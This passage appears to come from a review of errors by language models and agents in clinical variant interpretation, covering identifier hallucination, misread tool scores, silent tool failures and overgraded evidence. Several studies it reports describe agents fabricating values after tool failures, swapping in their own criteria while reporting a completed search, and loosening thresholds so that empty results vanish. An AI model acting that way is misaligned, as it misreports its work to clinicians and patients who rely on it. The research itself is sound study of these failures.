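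The form of the identifier matters too. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) found that GPT-4o gave the correct gene symbol for a protein 95.3% of the time. A model can partly work out a gene symbol because it resembles the full name, as with TP53 and "tumor protein p53", but it has to memorise an HPO code digit by digit. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a code and asked for the name, it was right 0.2% of the time, so asking the model to name the codes it had produced would not have been a useful check.

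Coordinates and rsIDs are also arbitrary numbers. In *Boosting GPT models for genomics analysis*, Lu and Cosgun (2025) asked GPT-4o which gene contained each of 300 variants drawn at random from ClinVar, and it was right less than 2% of the time. For variants in ten of the most studied human genes, it was right 68% of the time when given the coordinates but still did badly when given the rsID. Even after Lu and Cosgun trained GPT-4 on the full ClinVar records of 3,000 variants, it reproduced only about 20% of the fields correctly for variants in the training set.

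One wrong link of this kind can produce a whole paragraph of false but consistent evidence. In *ChatTogoVar*, Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked GPT-4o about rs34637584, a well-known variant in the gene LRRK2 that causes an inherited form of Parkinson's disease. GPT-4o placed it in PTEN and described the tumour syndrome that PTEN variants cause. PTEN variants do cause that syndrome, so the only false link is the one between the rsID and the gene.

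### Claims that fit a pattern

Models also fill gaps with whatever is true of something similar. Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025), in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, had GPT-4 (a version from November 2023) rank candidate genes for 32 Saudi families with undiagnosed genetic diseases, then checked its explanations. Most were factually correct, though often vague or irrelevant to the patient. The false ones tended to be near misses:

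- GPT-4 connected the gene MYH4 with deafness, one of the patient's symptoms. The gene that causes deafness is MYH14.
- It described a "TOR3A syndrome" that does not appear in the literature. A related gene, TOR1A, causes a movement disorder.
- It stated that SMPD3 is associated with Legg-Perthes disease, a childhood hip disorder. Kafkas and colleagues found no such link, although mice without the gene are abnormally small. The patient had Legg-Perthes disease, so the question itself had probably suggested half of the claim.
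- It called the protein made from GPR107 a receptor for glucose. The protein may well play a part in glucose metabolism through another molecule, but there is no evidence that it binds glucose.

The GPR107 claim shows how a real paper can be cited for something it does not say. GPT-4 gave no reference for the claim, but a search for GPR107 and glucose would have found real, relevant papers, and a reviewer who read only the title of one would have had no reason to object. Models can make this mistake even when they are given the paper. *CGBench* (2025), a test built from ClinGen's records, found that models misread or invented the contents of papers even when they chose the right label.

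The same study found that models altered the list of genes they were supposed to rank. Each prompt contained 5 to 100 genes. GPT-4 left out at least one gene in 14% to 42% of prompts, depending on the dataset and the wording, and added a gene that was not on the list in 0.8% to 3.7%. One version of the prompt told the model to rank only the genes supplied, but GPT-4 added genes more often with that version in all three datasets. As a result, a report can include a finding the patient does not have or omit the gene that causes the disease, and nothing in the answer shows that a gene is missing.

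### Real findings about another variant

Checking that a cited paper exists does not catch cases where its finding is real but concerns a different variant. Human curators also cite evidence for the wrong variant, as the LRP6 entry in ClinVar showed.

The main cause is that one variant can have many names. *Evidence Aggregator* (2025) reports that even LitVar2, the search service that AcmGENTIC uses, has trouble with them. Old numbering can also give two different variants the same name. In LDLR, the old and modern numbering differ by 21 positions, so a variant's name in a 1990s paper can match the modern name of a different variant if the same amino acid occurs at both positions.

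Because of this risk, Saadat and Fellay made AcmGENTIC return no decision on a paper, however convincing its experiments, unless it can match the variant in question to one in the paper. The model can accept an exact match or a looser one, such as "R158-W" for R158W. It can also accept a paper that tests only one variant in the gene, assuming that variant is the right one.

To test this, they took 466 pairs, each consisting of a variant and a paper that ClinGen's curators had cited for it. Each model had to say whether the paper's experiments showed damage (PS3) or no damage (BS3), and how strong the evidence was. The table gives the results for both models. The counts in the third and fourth rows are calculated from the published rates.

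| | gpt-4o-mini (2024) | o4-mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers not matched to the variant | 121 (26%) | 137 (30%) |
| Matched papers that received a decision | 99% | 92% |
| Correct when the curators found damage | 299 of 302 | 261 of 267 |
| Correct when the curators found no damage | 13 of 35 | 24 of 29 |
| Correct strength | 36% | 34% |

Curators had cited every paper for its variant, so an unmatched paper usually means that the model failed to recognise the variant. The no-decision rule therefore excluded more than a quarter of the evidence. The test included no papers about neighbouring variants, so it can't show the rule's benefit or how often either model would have wrongly accepted such a paper. Those errors are most likely among the looser matches, which made up 56 of gpt-4o-mini's 339 matches and 45 of o4-mini's 323.

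gpt-4o-mini was much worse than o4-mini at recognising harmless results. Its specificity, the share of harmless results that it recognised as harmless, was 0.37, compared with 0.83 for o4-mini. It reported damage for 22 of the 35 variants that had passed their laboratory tests. Such an error adds points toward pathogenic where the guideline would subtract them. Overall accuracy was similar, at 93% for gpt-4o-mini and 96% for o4-mini, because about nine in ten of the papers reported damage. A program that always answered "damage" would have scored about 90%. The specificity figures are rough because few papers reported harmless results, but the gap between the models is too large to be explained by chance.

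Part of o4-mini's advantage came from abstaining more often. It declined to judge 27 of the papers it had matched, while gpt-4o-mini declined two. When unmatched papers are included, o4-mini got the direction right for 285 of the 466 pairs, or 61%.

Neither model could grade the strength of evidence, and random guessing among the four levels would have been right a quarter of the time. Strength depends less on the size of the effect than on how well the experiment was validated, for instance how many known harmless and harmful variants it classified correctly. Papers often put such details in figures or supplementary files, which the models may not have seen or read properly. AcmGENTIC has a slower mode that analyses figures and tables separately, but Saadat and Fellay did not measure whether it helps.

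They also tested the earlier step of screening abstracts. The two models kept about 90% and 88% of the relevant papers, but also 41% and 35% of the irrelevant ones. This is a reasonable trade-off for a first filter, but it leaves many irrelevant papers in the matching step.

The successor to this study, *VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation* (2026), added two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the four at screening abstracts, but o4-mini still had the highest F1 score for judging the direction of the evidence, at 0.979. F1 combines how many damaging results a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one, but it can be high even when the model gets most of the harmless results wrong, as gpt-4o-mini did in the first study while scoring 0.96. Grading the strength of the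 evidence remained difficult for all four models, including the newer ones. Stronger models have since appeared, so the exact rates are out of date.

### How much retrieval helps

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program looks up the variant in a trusted database and adds the record to the prompt, so the model does not have to rely on memory. This works very well for simple facts. Lu and Cosgun connected GPT-4o to 190 million records from ClinVar, gnomAD and three other sources, then asked about 100 variants from each source. Without retrieval, GPT-4o had identified the correct gene for fewer than one in fifty ClinVar variants, but it now gave every field correctly.

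ChatTogoVar applies the same idea to broader questions, such as whether a variant affects the response to a drug. It extracts the rsID or HGVS name from the user's question and retrieves the matching record from TogoVar, a Japanese database of more than 800 million variants. In April 2025, Mitsuhashi and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o without the database, keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. Two healthcare professionals scored the answers to 150 questions. With the database, average accuracy rose from 2.35 to 7.94 out of 10, and the score for evidence support, which covers whether an answer relies on credible sources, rose from 2.76 to 8.28.

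ChatTogoVar did worst on comparisons between related variants and on drug response, which TogoVar covers poorly. Its prompt instructs the model to draw on its own knowledge when the record is insufficient, and to say when it does so. This makes the answers more complete, but the model can again misremember facts wherever the database has a gap. The test probably understates this problem, because the researchers chose 30 variants that recent papers had mentioned, partly to ensure that TogoVar had a record of each.

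In *Precision Grounding*, Du, Nagy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise 50 variants, once with ordinary web search and once with files that a tool called CATT had extracted from ClinVar, ClinGen and GenCC (a database of gene–disease links). CATT finds a variant by its exact ClinVar number. On a five-point scale, accuracy was 4.02 with web search and 4.76 with CATT, and completeness was 4.10 with web search and 4.94 with CATT.

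With web search, GPT-4o sometimes summarised the wrong variant or got its classification wrong, which did not happen with CATT. With both methods, it sometimes overstated pathogenicity or gave the wrong population frequencies or ACMG/AMP codes. CATT does not include gnomAD, so GPT-4o may have supplied some of the frequencies from memory. Du and colleagues list the types of error but not their counts. They class overstated pathogenicity as clinically negligible, which is fair if GPT-4o called a "likely pathogenic" variant "pathogenic", but not if it called an uncertain variant "likely pathogenic".

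Both systems also depend on the right identifier, which people supplied in both tests. An agent that recalls an rsID or a ClinVar number from memory may retrieve an accurate record of the wrong variant. The draft would then link misattributed evidence to a real database record, making it look more trustworthy than an unsupported claim. A conversion program should therefore produce the identifier from the patient's variant file, and fixed code can look it up again before anyone relies on the draft.

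Retrieval also helps less when few papers exist on a variant. *Benchmarking generative AI tools for literature retrieval and summarization*, a 2025 preprint, compared several tools on genomic variants and found that their performance depended strongly on the number of papers available. VarChat, a tool built for variants, came first and GPT-4o second, while Perplexity and ScholarAI ranked lowest on most measures even though both specialise in finding literature. Variants of uncertain significance often have few papers or none, so retrieval is likely to help least with the variants that laboratories find hardest to classify.

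## How do agents misread tool outputs that are correct?

Many variants that affect disease risk lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Some change how strongly a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, binds to the DNA. Prediction programs estimate this change by scoring the sequence with the reference base and again with the variant, which gives two binding probabilities. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (Dutta, Obusan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when a language model read two such scores.

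An early prototype of the ARGUS agent used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, to interpret rs6983267, a variant in a region that affects cancer risk. For the transcription factor SP1, the scores were 0.007 with the reference base and 0.0009 with the variant. The model's interpretation was "a gain in binding with log_odds_ratio of 3.02". ARGUS counts a factor as bound only at a score of 0.5 or above, so the scores showed no binding with either base, and therefore no gain.

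The 3.02 is roughly correct as arithmetic. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the reference base they are 0.007/0.993 = 0.00705, and for the variant they are 0.0009/0.9991 = 0.00090. The first is 7.8 times the second, and the base-2 logarithm of 7.8 is 2.97. Rounding in the published probabilities can explain the small difference from 3.02. But an odds ratio doesn't show how large the probabilities are. Multiplying the odds by 7.8 can raise a probability from 30% to 77%, which would matter a great deal, but here it raises it only from 0.09% to 0.7%.

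The model also got the direction wrong, which Dutta and colleagues don't mention. The reference base has the higher score, so any effect of the variant would be a loss of binding. The 3.02 is positive because it compares the reference base with the variant, and the model probably misread the plus sign as a gain.

This is one case with a small, old model, and the paper gives no error rate. The scores are also uncertain, because SP1 scores 0.9995 with both bases in the final results and the paper doesn't explain the change. The model still misread the numbers it received, and the developers have since moved the classification of such scores into fixed code.

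Scores near the top of the range can also mislead. Data from 15 laboratory experiments showed that another transcription factor, FOXA1, binds significantly more to the reference base, but the program returned 0.995 with both bases. The program had reached the top of its range, so its score could no longer reflect the difference, and the equal scores could be mistaken for clear evidence that the variant has no effect.

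### Wrong tools, wrong arguments and early stops

*Beyond GeneGPT* (Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2025) classifies the errors of OpenBioLLM, a successor to GeneGPT. GeneGPT was an early system that let a language model query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). OpenBioLLM uses several agents to choose a tool, build the query, judge whether the result is sufficient, and write the answer. The version analyzed used Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which are now old. It made 134 errors on 600 questions about genes, variants and sequences, counting partly correct answers as errors.

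| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 1 | Running a sequence comparison when the question needs a record lookup |
| Wrong arguments | 26 | Searching the gene database instead of OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases |
| Misunderstanding | 2 | Returning a gene's alias as its official name |
| Stopping too early | 2 | Listing some of a gene's aliases without fetching the rest |
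| Too little information in the result | 89 | Finding the right chromosome but not the expected position |
| Marking problems | 14 | Giving a correct answer in a slightly different format |

Agents almost never chose the wrong tool. All 26 errors in the arguments they passed to tools came from questions that needed several queries in a row, such as finding the gene for a variant and then looking up what the gene does. When an argument is wrong, the tool's output can be correct for that argument but not answer the intended query.

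A missing argument can have the same effect. In an earlier trial, a Qwen model had to find which chromosome carries the gene RGS16. It left out the setting that sorts results by relevance, so unrelated records moved up the list. The system fetched only the first five or ten records, which may not include the right one.

In the same trial, the model misread a list that contained the answer. The question asked for the official symbol of a gene with the alias TFA. TFA is also the official symbol of a different gene, and the database lists official symbols first. The model chose the wrong gene, although the right one was further down the list.

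Using a larger model doesn't always keep an agent from ending a search too early. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter models that ran the queries with 32-billion-parameter ones, the score for locating disease genes fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The smaller models found the disease record, got the related genes, and looked up each gene's position. The larger ones often relied on the disease summary alone, which was faster but gave incomplete answers. However, the larger models did better at listing gene aliases.

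An agent can also call the right tool correctly and then ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests for this with 750 tasks in which a mock tool returns something different from what the model probably learned in training, so the final answer shows which one the model used. In genomics, the risk would be greatest for well-known variants that experts have recently reclassified, since the training data may include hundreds of papers with the old classification.

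### Genome builds and transcripts

Most of the 89 errors in the largest group came from one task, in which OpenBioLLM had to locate a DNA sequence in the human genome. It got none of the 50 questions fully right. Naming the correct chromosome earned half a point, so its average score of 0.46 implies that it found the right chromosome about 46 times but gave a different position from the answer key. The answer key uses the genome build GRCh38, while NCBI's search often returns positions from GRCh37 or from separately sequenced fragments. Many of these positions may therefore have been correct in their own build.

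The question didn't name a genome build, so *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) replaced the answer key with positions that a program had checked against one defined reference. A coordinate without a build can't be checked, and in a clinical report it could refer to a different base from the one intended.

An agent that uses the wrong reference genome early in an analysis may carry the error through every later step. Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, describe how an incompatible reference genome can affect alignment, then annotation, and finally a polished biological explanation. The review doesn't estimate how often this happens, but in *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), a test of long bioinformatics analyses, agents took gene coordinates from the wrong genome version in one task.

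Agents can make a similar mistake with transcripts. Annotation software can return a separate result for each transcript of a gene, and all of them can be correct. Suppose a variant creates an early stop signal in a short transcript that the affected organ hardly uses, but lies outside the coding sequence of the main transcript. An agent that picks the most severe result could apply PVS1, even though the variant might not affect the protein made from the main transcript. PVS1 is worth 8 points, which is enough on its own for "likely pathogenic".

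None of the error analyses in this section counts wrong transcripts, so their frequency is unknown. AcmGENTIC, Saadat and Fellay's literature pipeline, records the transcript along with the variant's other names before it searches for papers. This helps the agent track which transcript a name refers to, but someone still has to decide which transcript matters for the disease.

### Empty results

When an agent looks up a variant in gnomAD and gets nothing back, there are at least four possible reasons:

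- Sequencing covered the position well in many people, and none of them carried the variant.
- Sequencing covered the position poorly, so the database could have missed carriers.
- The query used the wrong build or the wrong spelling of the variant.
- The request failed, and the software passed on an empty record instead of an error message.

An empty result from a population database supports PM2, the rarity criterion, only if the query worked and sequencing has read the position in enough people. If none of *n* copies of the chromosome carries the variant, its frequency is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For a position read in 800,000 people, or 1.6 million copies, that limit is about 1 in 530,000. For a position read in only 200 people, or 400 copies, the limit is 0.75%, so the variant could still be too common to cause a rare, severe disease that needs only one damaged copy of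 the gene. If the query fails, *n* is zero and the result provides no information about frequency.

A false PM2 adds one point at supporting strength, which is enough to move a variant with 5 points from uncertain to likely pathogenic. The error can be larger than one point if a correct search would have shown that the variant is common, because the agent has then also missed strong evidence against pathogenicity.

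Conventional software also treats missing frequencies as low ones. When Chin and colleagues chose likely artefacts for one of their tests of AVA, they copied a rule from an existing clinical pipeline that passes a variant if its gnomAD frequency is 1% or less, or if the field is blank. The rule is reasonable for a filter because it keeps variants of unknown frequency for further review. But an agent makes an error if it later concludes that such a variant is rare because it passed.

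Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how agents react when a tool returns nothing usable. Their 1,024 test items covered 16 kinds of internal system rather than genomic databases. When the tool reported an error, the models never made up a value. When the tool reported "ok" but the value was empty, outdated, damaged or otherwise unusable, the rate of dishonest answers reached 45.3%. The rate also depended on the prompt, rising from 10.2% under a neutral prompt to 24.7% under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents.

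Sethi and Kenzhebayev examined nine frameworks and found that none specifies what a model should do when a tool fails. In their comparison of prompts, adding one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, a query in the wrong genome build can succeed technically, so the model could honestly report success and still misread the result.

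Literature searches are harder still because a search tool cannot detect its own failures, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out. It may return the closest papers it has, even if none concerns the variant. An agent that notices the mismatch may report that no laboratory study exists, when the search only failed to find one.

A search can run correctly and still not show an effect, for several different reasons. ARGUS checks its predictions against a database of binding experiments. The database has a table for SP1, but it doesn't include rs6983267, so there is no result. For another factor, RAD21, five experiments found no significant difference between the variant's two bases, which is some information but doesn't prove that the variant has no effect. ARGUS records the missing SP1 result as "unavailable" and the RAD21 result as neutral, and counts neither as evidence against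 an effect.

### Reads from borderline tumour variants

The AVA agent decides from the sequencing reads whether a borderline tumour variant is a real mutation or an artefact. The main test used 300 variants that each appeared in 5% to 20% of reads from a public breast cancer cell line. Half were real and half were artefacts, according to a list that many laboratories built together.

Chin and colleagues ran each model five times and compared the results with those of the best possible cut-off. That cut-off requires at least seven reads that show the variant, a number calculated by multiplying the share of reads that show it by the total number of reads. They also tested 40 easy variants, whose read shares were so high or low that a cut-off should get them right.

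| Method | Accuracy on 300 borderline variants | Real mutations missed | Artefacts accepted | Accuracy on 40 easy variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA with GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.7% | 1.8 | 20.0 | 93.0% |
| AVA with Gemma 4 31b | 92.1% | 12.0 | 11.6 | 95.5% |
| AVA with Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.3% | 6.6 | 22.4 | 91.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash without tools | 90.0% | 1.8 | 28.2 | 92.0% |
| FilterMutectCalls (statistical filter) | 92.0% | 12 | 12 | 97.5% |
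| Best cut-off | 81.0% | 38 | 17 | 100% |

(The paper gives 17 accepted artefacts for the cut-off, but its accuracy and precision figures imply 19.)

AVA beat the cut-off mostly by finding more real mutations. With GLM 5.3 Flash, AVA missed about 2 of 150 real mutations, while the cut-off missed 38, but AVA accepted slightly more artefacts. Running extra code helped the model reject artefacts. Without tools, the same model missed equally few mutations but accepted about eight more artefacts than it did with them.

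On the easy variants, every version of AVA did worse than the cut-off. AVA with GLM 5.3 Flash got about 3 of the 40 wrong. By these figures, it would make more errors overall than the cut-off in any sample with more than about 1.7 easy variants per borderline one. Chin and colleagues suggest using a cut-off for the easy variants and giving the agent only the borderline ones, which would avoid the agent's extra errors on easy variants.

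Chin and colleagues also tested AVA on patient data from RNA sequencing, which reads the RNA copies that cells make from their genes. They used Gemma 4 31b because it can run on a hospital's own computers, which keeps the data private. On 56 variants, AVA was right 82.1% of the time, against 62.5% for the best cut-off and 50.0% for the hospital's usual one. They had drawn equal numbers of real mutations and artefacts from each side of the usual cut-off, so it was bound to score 50% and the comparison with it means little. AVA missed more real mutations than the best cut-off here (7.7 against 5, out of 28), but it accepted far fewer artefacts. The artefacts were only presumed to be false, because they had passed a set of filters.

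The sub-agents' recorded reasoning shows that when only a few reads support a variant, AVA tends to trust the clean-looking ones too much and dismiss weak signs of an artefact. In one example from the paper, a variant appeared in 3 of 38 tumour reads. Two of the three matched the reference everywhere except at the variant, and the agent called them "pristine". However, one of the 39 reads from the patient's healthy tissue showed the same change. A mutation that arose in the tumour should be absent from healthy tissue, whereas a recurring machine error can appear in both. The agent dismissed the healthy-tissue read as low-quality noise and accepted the variant, which was an artefact.

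The agent's reasoning had some basis. The read from healthy tissue was of low quality, and the agent had correctly accepted the four-read variant described earlier partly because its reads were clean. But in that case, none of the 58 reads from healthy tissue showed the change. The agent gave the real mutation a 75% chance of being real and the artefact a 74% chance, so its stated confidence would not have helped a reviewer tell them apart.

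In a third case, AVA did take healthy tissue into account. Seven clean-looking reads supported the variant, enough to pass the cut-off, but the agent found that all seven also matched a nearly identical sequence about 146,000 bases away. The change also appeared in two reads from healthy tissue, and the agent correctly rejected the variant. Chin and colleagues haven't counted how often AVA ignores such warnings, so it isn't clear how many of the 20 accepted artefacts resulted from this error. They also warn that the models may have seen the public cell-line data during training.

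### Runs that finish with the wrong settings

Three larger tests from 2026 found related problems in other areas of biology. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequencing data from viruses, bacteria and other microbes. Agents almost always used established tools, and their mistakes came from how they chose a reference or database, set thresholds and normalised the data (made samples comparable). In LatchBio VariantBench, agents similarly applied plausible but overly strict filters. The output usually looks normal despite such mistakes, because a program that compares reads with the wrong reference still produces a complete table.

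In BioSecBench-Surveillance, some agents ran the right analysis but drew the wrong conclusion. This was most common when the task didn't tell them what to look for. Agents passed only 20% of attempts at finding unexpected organisms. They often failed because they dismissed small amounts of a dangerous organism as background. AVA's sub-agent made a similar mistake when it dismissed the read from healthy tissue. In both cases, the tool had reported the important signal, but the signal was weak and could have had a harmless explanation.

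Shaked and Nagisetty used a language model to describe each failed attempt in OmicsBench and software to group similar descriptions. Most of the benchmark's tasks concern gene activity rather than variants. They found a recognisable pattern in 42% of the failures. For all but one of the 14 combinations of model and harness, 22% to 34% of those failures came from agents that replaced the stated criterion with their own. For example, some agents tested only a list of genes they had written themselves instead of the whole dataset, so they could not find genes outside the list. In a clinical laboratory, an agent that considered only the genes it associated with a patient's symptoms could likewise miss the cause and still report a completed search.

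Agents also did worse on steps that relied on their own earlier answers. This matters for clinical genomics, where each step builds on the one before.

Failures that stop a run are easier to notice. In *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), agents had to reproduce the analyses of 20 published studies from raw data. The lowest-scoring quarter of runs were about twice as likely as the average run to end too early or to repeat the same failing command. Wrong settings were less common in these runs, probably because an agent has to get partway through an analysis before it can choose them. A laboratory that checks only whether a run finished would therefore catch the crudest failures but miss many errors in runs that look successful.

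Automatic repair can hide such errors. If a filter returns no variants, an agent may loosen the threshold and try again. Ang and colleagues distinguish this from fixing a file path or a missing program, because changing the threshold, genome build or database can change what the result means. If the system saves only the last successful run, a reviewer will see a list of variants without knowing that the original analysis found none.

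## Why does correct evidence still lead to a wrong conclusion?

An agent can find the right paper, read every number in it correctly, and still misjudge how much the evidence counts or what conclusion follows. It may treat a weak experiment as a strong one, combine the criteria wrongly, or report that a tumour resists a drug and then recommend that drug. A reviewer who checks only the references will miss these errors, because every paper is real and supports the sentence that cites it.

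Researchers can measure such errors by giving a model the evidence and marking only what it makes of it.

### Judging what a paper is worth

*CGBench* gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 the full text of papers that ClinGen's curators had used, along with the variant, the disease, the inheritance pattern and the expert panel's wording of the ACMG/AMP criteria. In the scoring task, the models had to name the criteria that the curators had applied in each of 205 cases, and the researchers collected five answers per case.

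The models usually named criteria on the correct side, pathogenic or benign. GPT-4o did best, at 86%. But only 38% of its criteria exactly matched the curators' choice, and the best model on exact matches, o4-mini, reached 42%.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, found more of the curators' exact criteria than the other models did but got the overall direction right less often. The three reasoning models in the test (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and o4-mini) found 47% to 52% of the criteria, compared with 32% to 43% for the other five models. They got the direction right in 74% to 78% of their answers, compared with 81% to 86% for the others.

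The verification task is narrower: models judge only whether a paper meets a given criterion. The curators had answered "not met" in 57% of the 242 cases, but four of the eight models answered "met" about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o, which had the best overall score, accepted 80% of the criteria that the curators had accepted and 56% of those they had rejected. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage, and o4-mini, the best model at naming exact criteria, did barely better than guessing.

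Accepting too many criteria is dangerous in a scoring system that adds points, because one wrongly accepted criterion can change a variant's class. Worked examples in the prompt hardly helped. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.634 to 0.657 with ten examples and fell back with twenty or thirty.

The models also overcounted experimental evidence that a gene causes a disease. ClinGen's curators recorded an average of 1.3 pieces of experimental evidence per case, while the four models in this part of the test recorded 2.3 to 3.4. Each type of experiment has a default score, which curators raise or lower when the work is better or worse than usual. o4-mini matched the curators' decision to raise, lower or keep the score in 44.5% of cases, and GPT-4o in 34.2%. Since models also graded strength poorly in the AcmGENTIC test, Saadat and Fellay advise treating a model's proposed strength as a hypothesis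 for a curator to check.

### A correct label with a different reason

The curators had also written down why they applied each criterion. *CGBench* used another language model to judge whether explanations from three of the tested models referred to the same evidence as the curators' explanations and drew the same conclusion from it. This comparison included only cases where the tested model had named the right criterion.

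When the models answered correctly, the judge found that their explanation matched the curators' in 48.6% of cases for GPT-4o, 53.4% for Llama 4 and 65.7% for o4-mini. With 30 examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's rate rose to 70.4%, although the examples may mostly have taught it to write like a curator.

These rates are rough, because the judge agreed only moderately with a manual review (an F1 score of 0.744) and some of the mismatched explanations may be reasonable alternative readings of the paper. Even so, they give reason not to trust an explanation just because the label is right. If an explanation cites the wrong experiment as the reason a variant meets PS3, a specialist may check that experiment and never look at the one that justifies the criterion.

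### Combining criteria into a class

Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues (2025), in *VariantBench*, tested the next step, in which the model combines several criteria into one class. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published this test, which is unrelated to LatchBio VariantBench. It contains 100 missense variants, 20 for each of the five classes, and covers five criteria. PM2 and PP3 are the rarity and prediction criteria from the invented case. The other three carry more weight:

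- PS1: the variant causes the same amino acid change as a known pathogenic variant (strong).
- BS1: the variant is more common than the disease would allow (strong, toward benign).
- BA1: at least 5% of the chromosomes in some population carry the variant, which is enough for a benign classification on its own.

Each prompt gave the variant's name, its frequency and scores from several prediction programs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus, all now older models, had to mark each criterion as true or false, choose a class and explain their reasoning. Fixed code produced the answer key from the same kind of data.

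Gemini and GPT-4o were much better at recognising single criteria than at choosing the class. Their F1 scores for criteria were between 0.78 and 0.88, yet Gemini, which Basharat and colleagues rank first for classification, got only about half of the classes right. Claude 3 Opus got about 21% right, which is close to chance. More than 95% of the explanations from both Gemini and GPT-4o cited the numbers behind the criteria. This measure is superficial because it checks only whether a number appears in the text, but it shows that an explanation can cite the evidence even when the class is wrong.

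The models rarely used the more heavily weighted criteria unless the prompt made the evidence explicit. Without the explicit evidence, all three had F1 scores near zero on PS1. When the prompt added one line stating whether ClinVar listed the same amino acid change as pathogenic, Gemini and GPT-4o applied PS1 almost perfectly, while Claude 3 Opus had an F1 score of only 0.08. Gemini and GPT-4o could therefore apply the criterion but had lacked the ClinVar information, which an agent that queries ClinVar would have had.

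Even Gemini and GPT-4o scored only 0.28 to 0.31 on BS1, partly because of how the test was set up. Its code applies BS1 to frequencies from 0.01% up to 5%, but the prompt didn't give those limits. The guideline doesn't give them either, because the frequency that counts as too high depends on the disease.

The answer key also labels 20 variants "pathogenic" when the guideline would classify them as likely pathogenic at most. The guideline requires 10 points for "pathogenic", but the criteria available in the test, PS1, PM2 and PP3, add up to at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. With the PS1 line in the prompt, GPT-4o called about 80% of these 20 variants likely pathogenic. The test counts those answers as wrong, although they are correct under the guideline.

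GPT-4o made a real error on the variants that the key lists as likely pathogenic, calling about 72.5% of them uncertain. Under the test's published rules, these variants meet all three pathogenic criteria, and GPT-4o recognised PS1 and PP3 almost every time. The woman in the invented case would have faced the opposite of her earlier risk, with a report that correctly codes strong evidence of pathogenicity but still classifies the variant as uncertain.

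Complete systems such as ClinGeX can do much better than models used alone. *Science Translational Medicine* describes the workflow in *AI-CURA, an automated LLM workflow for high-accuracy genetic variant classification* as performing as well as human experts.

### Cancer evidence graded too high

An early study of cancer variants, *Benchmarking large language models GPT-4o, llama 3.1, and qwen 2.5* (Lin, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found that models tend to overrate the evidence. The three models graded variants on the OncoKB and CIViC scales. They were given only the gene, alteration and cancer type, and had to supply the rest from their training. All three models date from 2024, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

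On 625 OncoKB entries, the models chose the right evidence level 31% to 34% of the time. On 4,426 CIViC entries, where level A is the strongest evidence and E the weakest, they were right 12% to 25% of the time. Always answering "C" would have scored 35%. The models tended to rate level B entries as A, and level C entries as B or A.

The prompt may explain part of that tendency, because it named neither the drug nor the study. CIViC grades each finding separately, so one variant in one cancer can have entries at several levels. A model that gave the highest level for a well-known variant would have been wrong on all of that variant's weaker entries.

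The models' explanations suggest that they also overrated evidence by applying what is known about one alteration to a related one. Fusion of the gene NTRK1 with another gene can drive a tumour and make it sensitive to drugs called TRK inhibitors. The variant NTRK1 Q570* instead puts a stop signal in the gene, and nothing suggests that it activates the protein. Llama 3.1 concluded that it does activate the protein and graded the evidence A, while GPT-4o predicted that TRK inhibitors would work and graded it B. All three models also overrated a variant in the gene MSH6 because it shifts the reading frame, which usually destroys a protein. This variant removes only the last two amino acids and is fairly common in healthy people.

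The most worrying errors concerned drug resistance. OncoKB has separate levels, R1 and R2, for variants that make a drug fail. The models often put these variants in levels 1 to 4, which are for variants that make a drug work, so they reported a real association between the variant and the drug but reversed its meaning.

The bias toward higher grades did not extend to every task. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether each of 10,506 variants from real hospital reports was clinically relevant or of uncertain significance. It was right 73% of the time and mostly erred in the other direction, calling nearly half of the relevant variants uncertain. In *Open-Source vs Proprietary GPT Models for Cancer Variant Interpretation* (2026), the group reported that a newer open model, gpt-oss 120b, reached 77% on the same variants.

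### Drugs that the tumour resists

Ashrafi and Daneshjou examined drug resistance in much more detail in *From Mutation to Medication* (November 2026). They collected 1,464 cases from five databases, each consisting of a gene, an alteration, a cancer and a drug that the alteration makes ineffective. For example, the T315I alteration in the ABL1 gene stops the drug imatinib from working in chronic myeloid leukaemia.

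Ashrafi and Daneshjou first had to clean the databases by removing entries that named only a gene or described resistance as conditional. Otherwise, a simple search would have listed ABL1 T315I as resistant to ponatinib, although doctors use ponatinib to treat cancers with that mutation. It would also have listed olaparib as ineffective against tumours with BRCA1 mutations, which are the reason for prescribing it. The entry that caused the olaparib error was about a second mutation that can appear later and restore the gene.

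The main test used 312 resistance cases from CIViC and, as controls, 418 CIViC cases in which the alteration makes the tumour sensitive to the drug. Each prompt described a 62-year-old patient with metastatic cancer, gave the alteration and asked whether the proposed drug was suitable. The model could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, answer that the evidence was insufficient, or advise against it. The first two answers count as endorsing the drug.

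The first nine models endorsed drugs in resistance cases at rates from 21.8% to 81.4%. GPT-5, a tenth model added later, matched the lowest rate.

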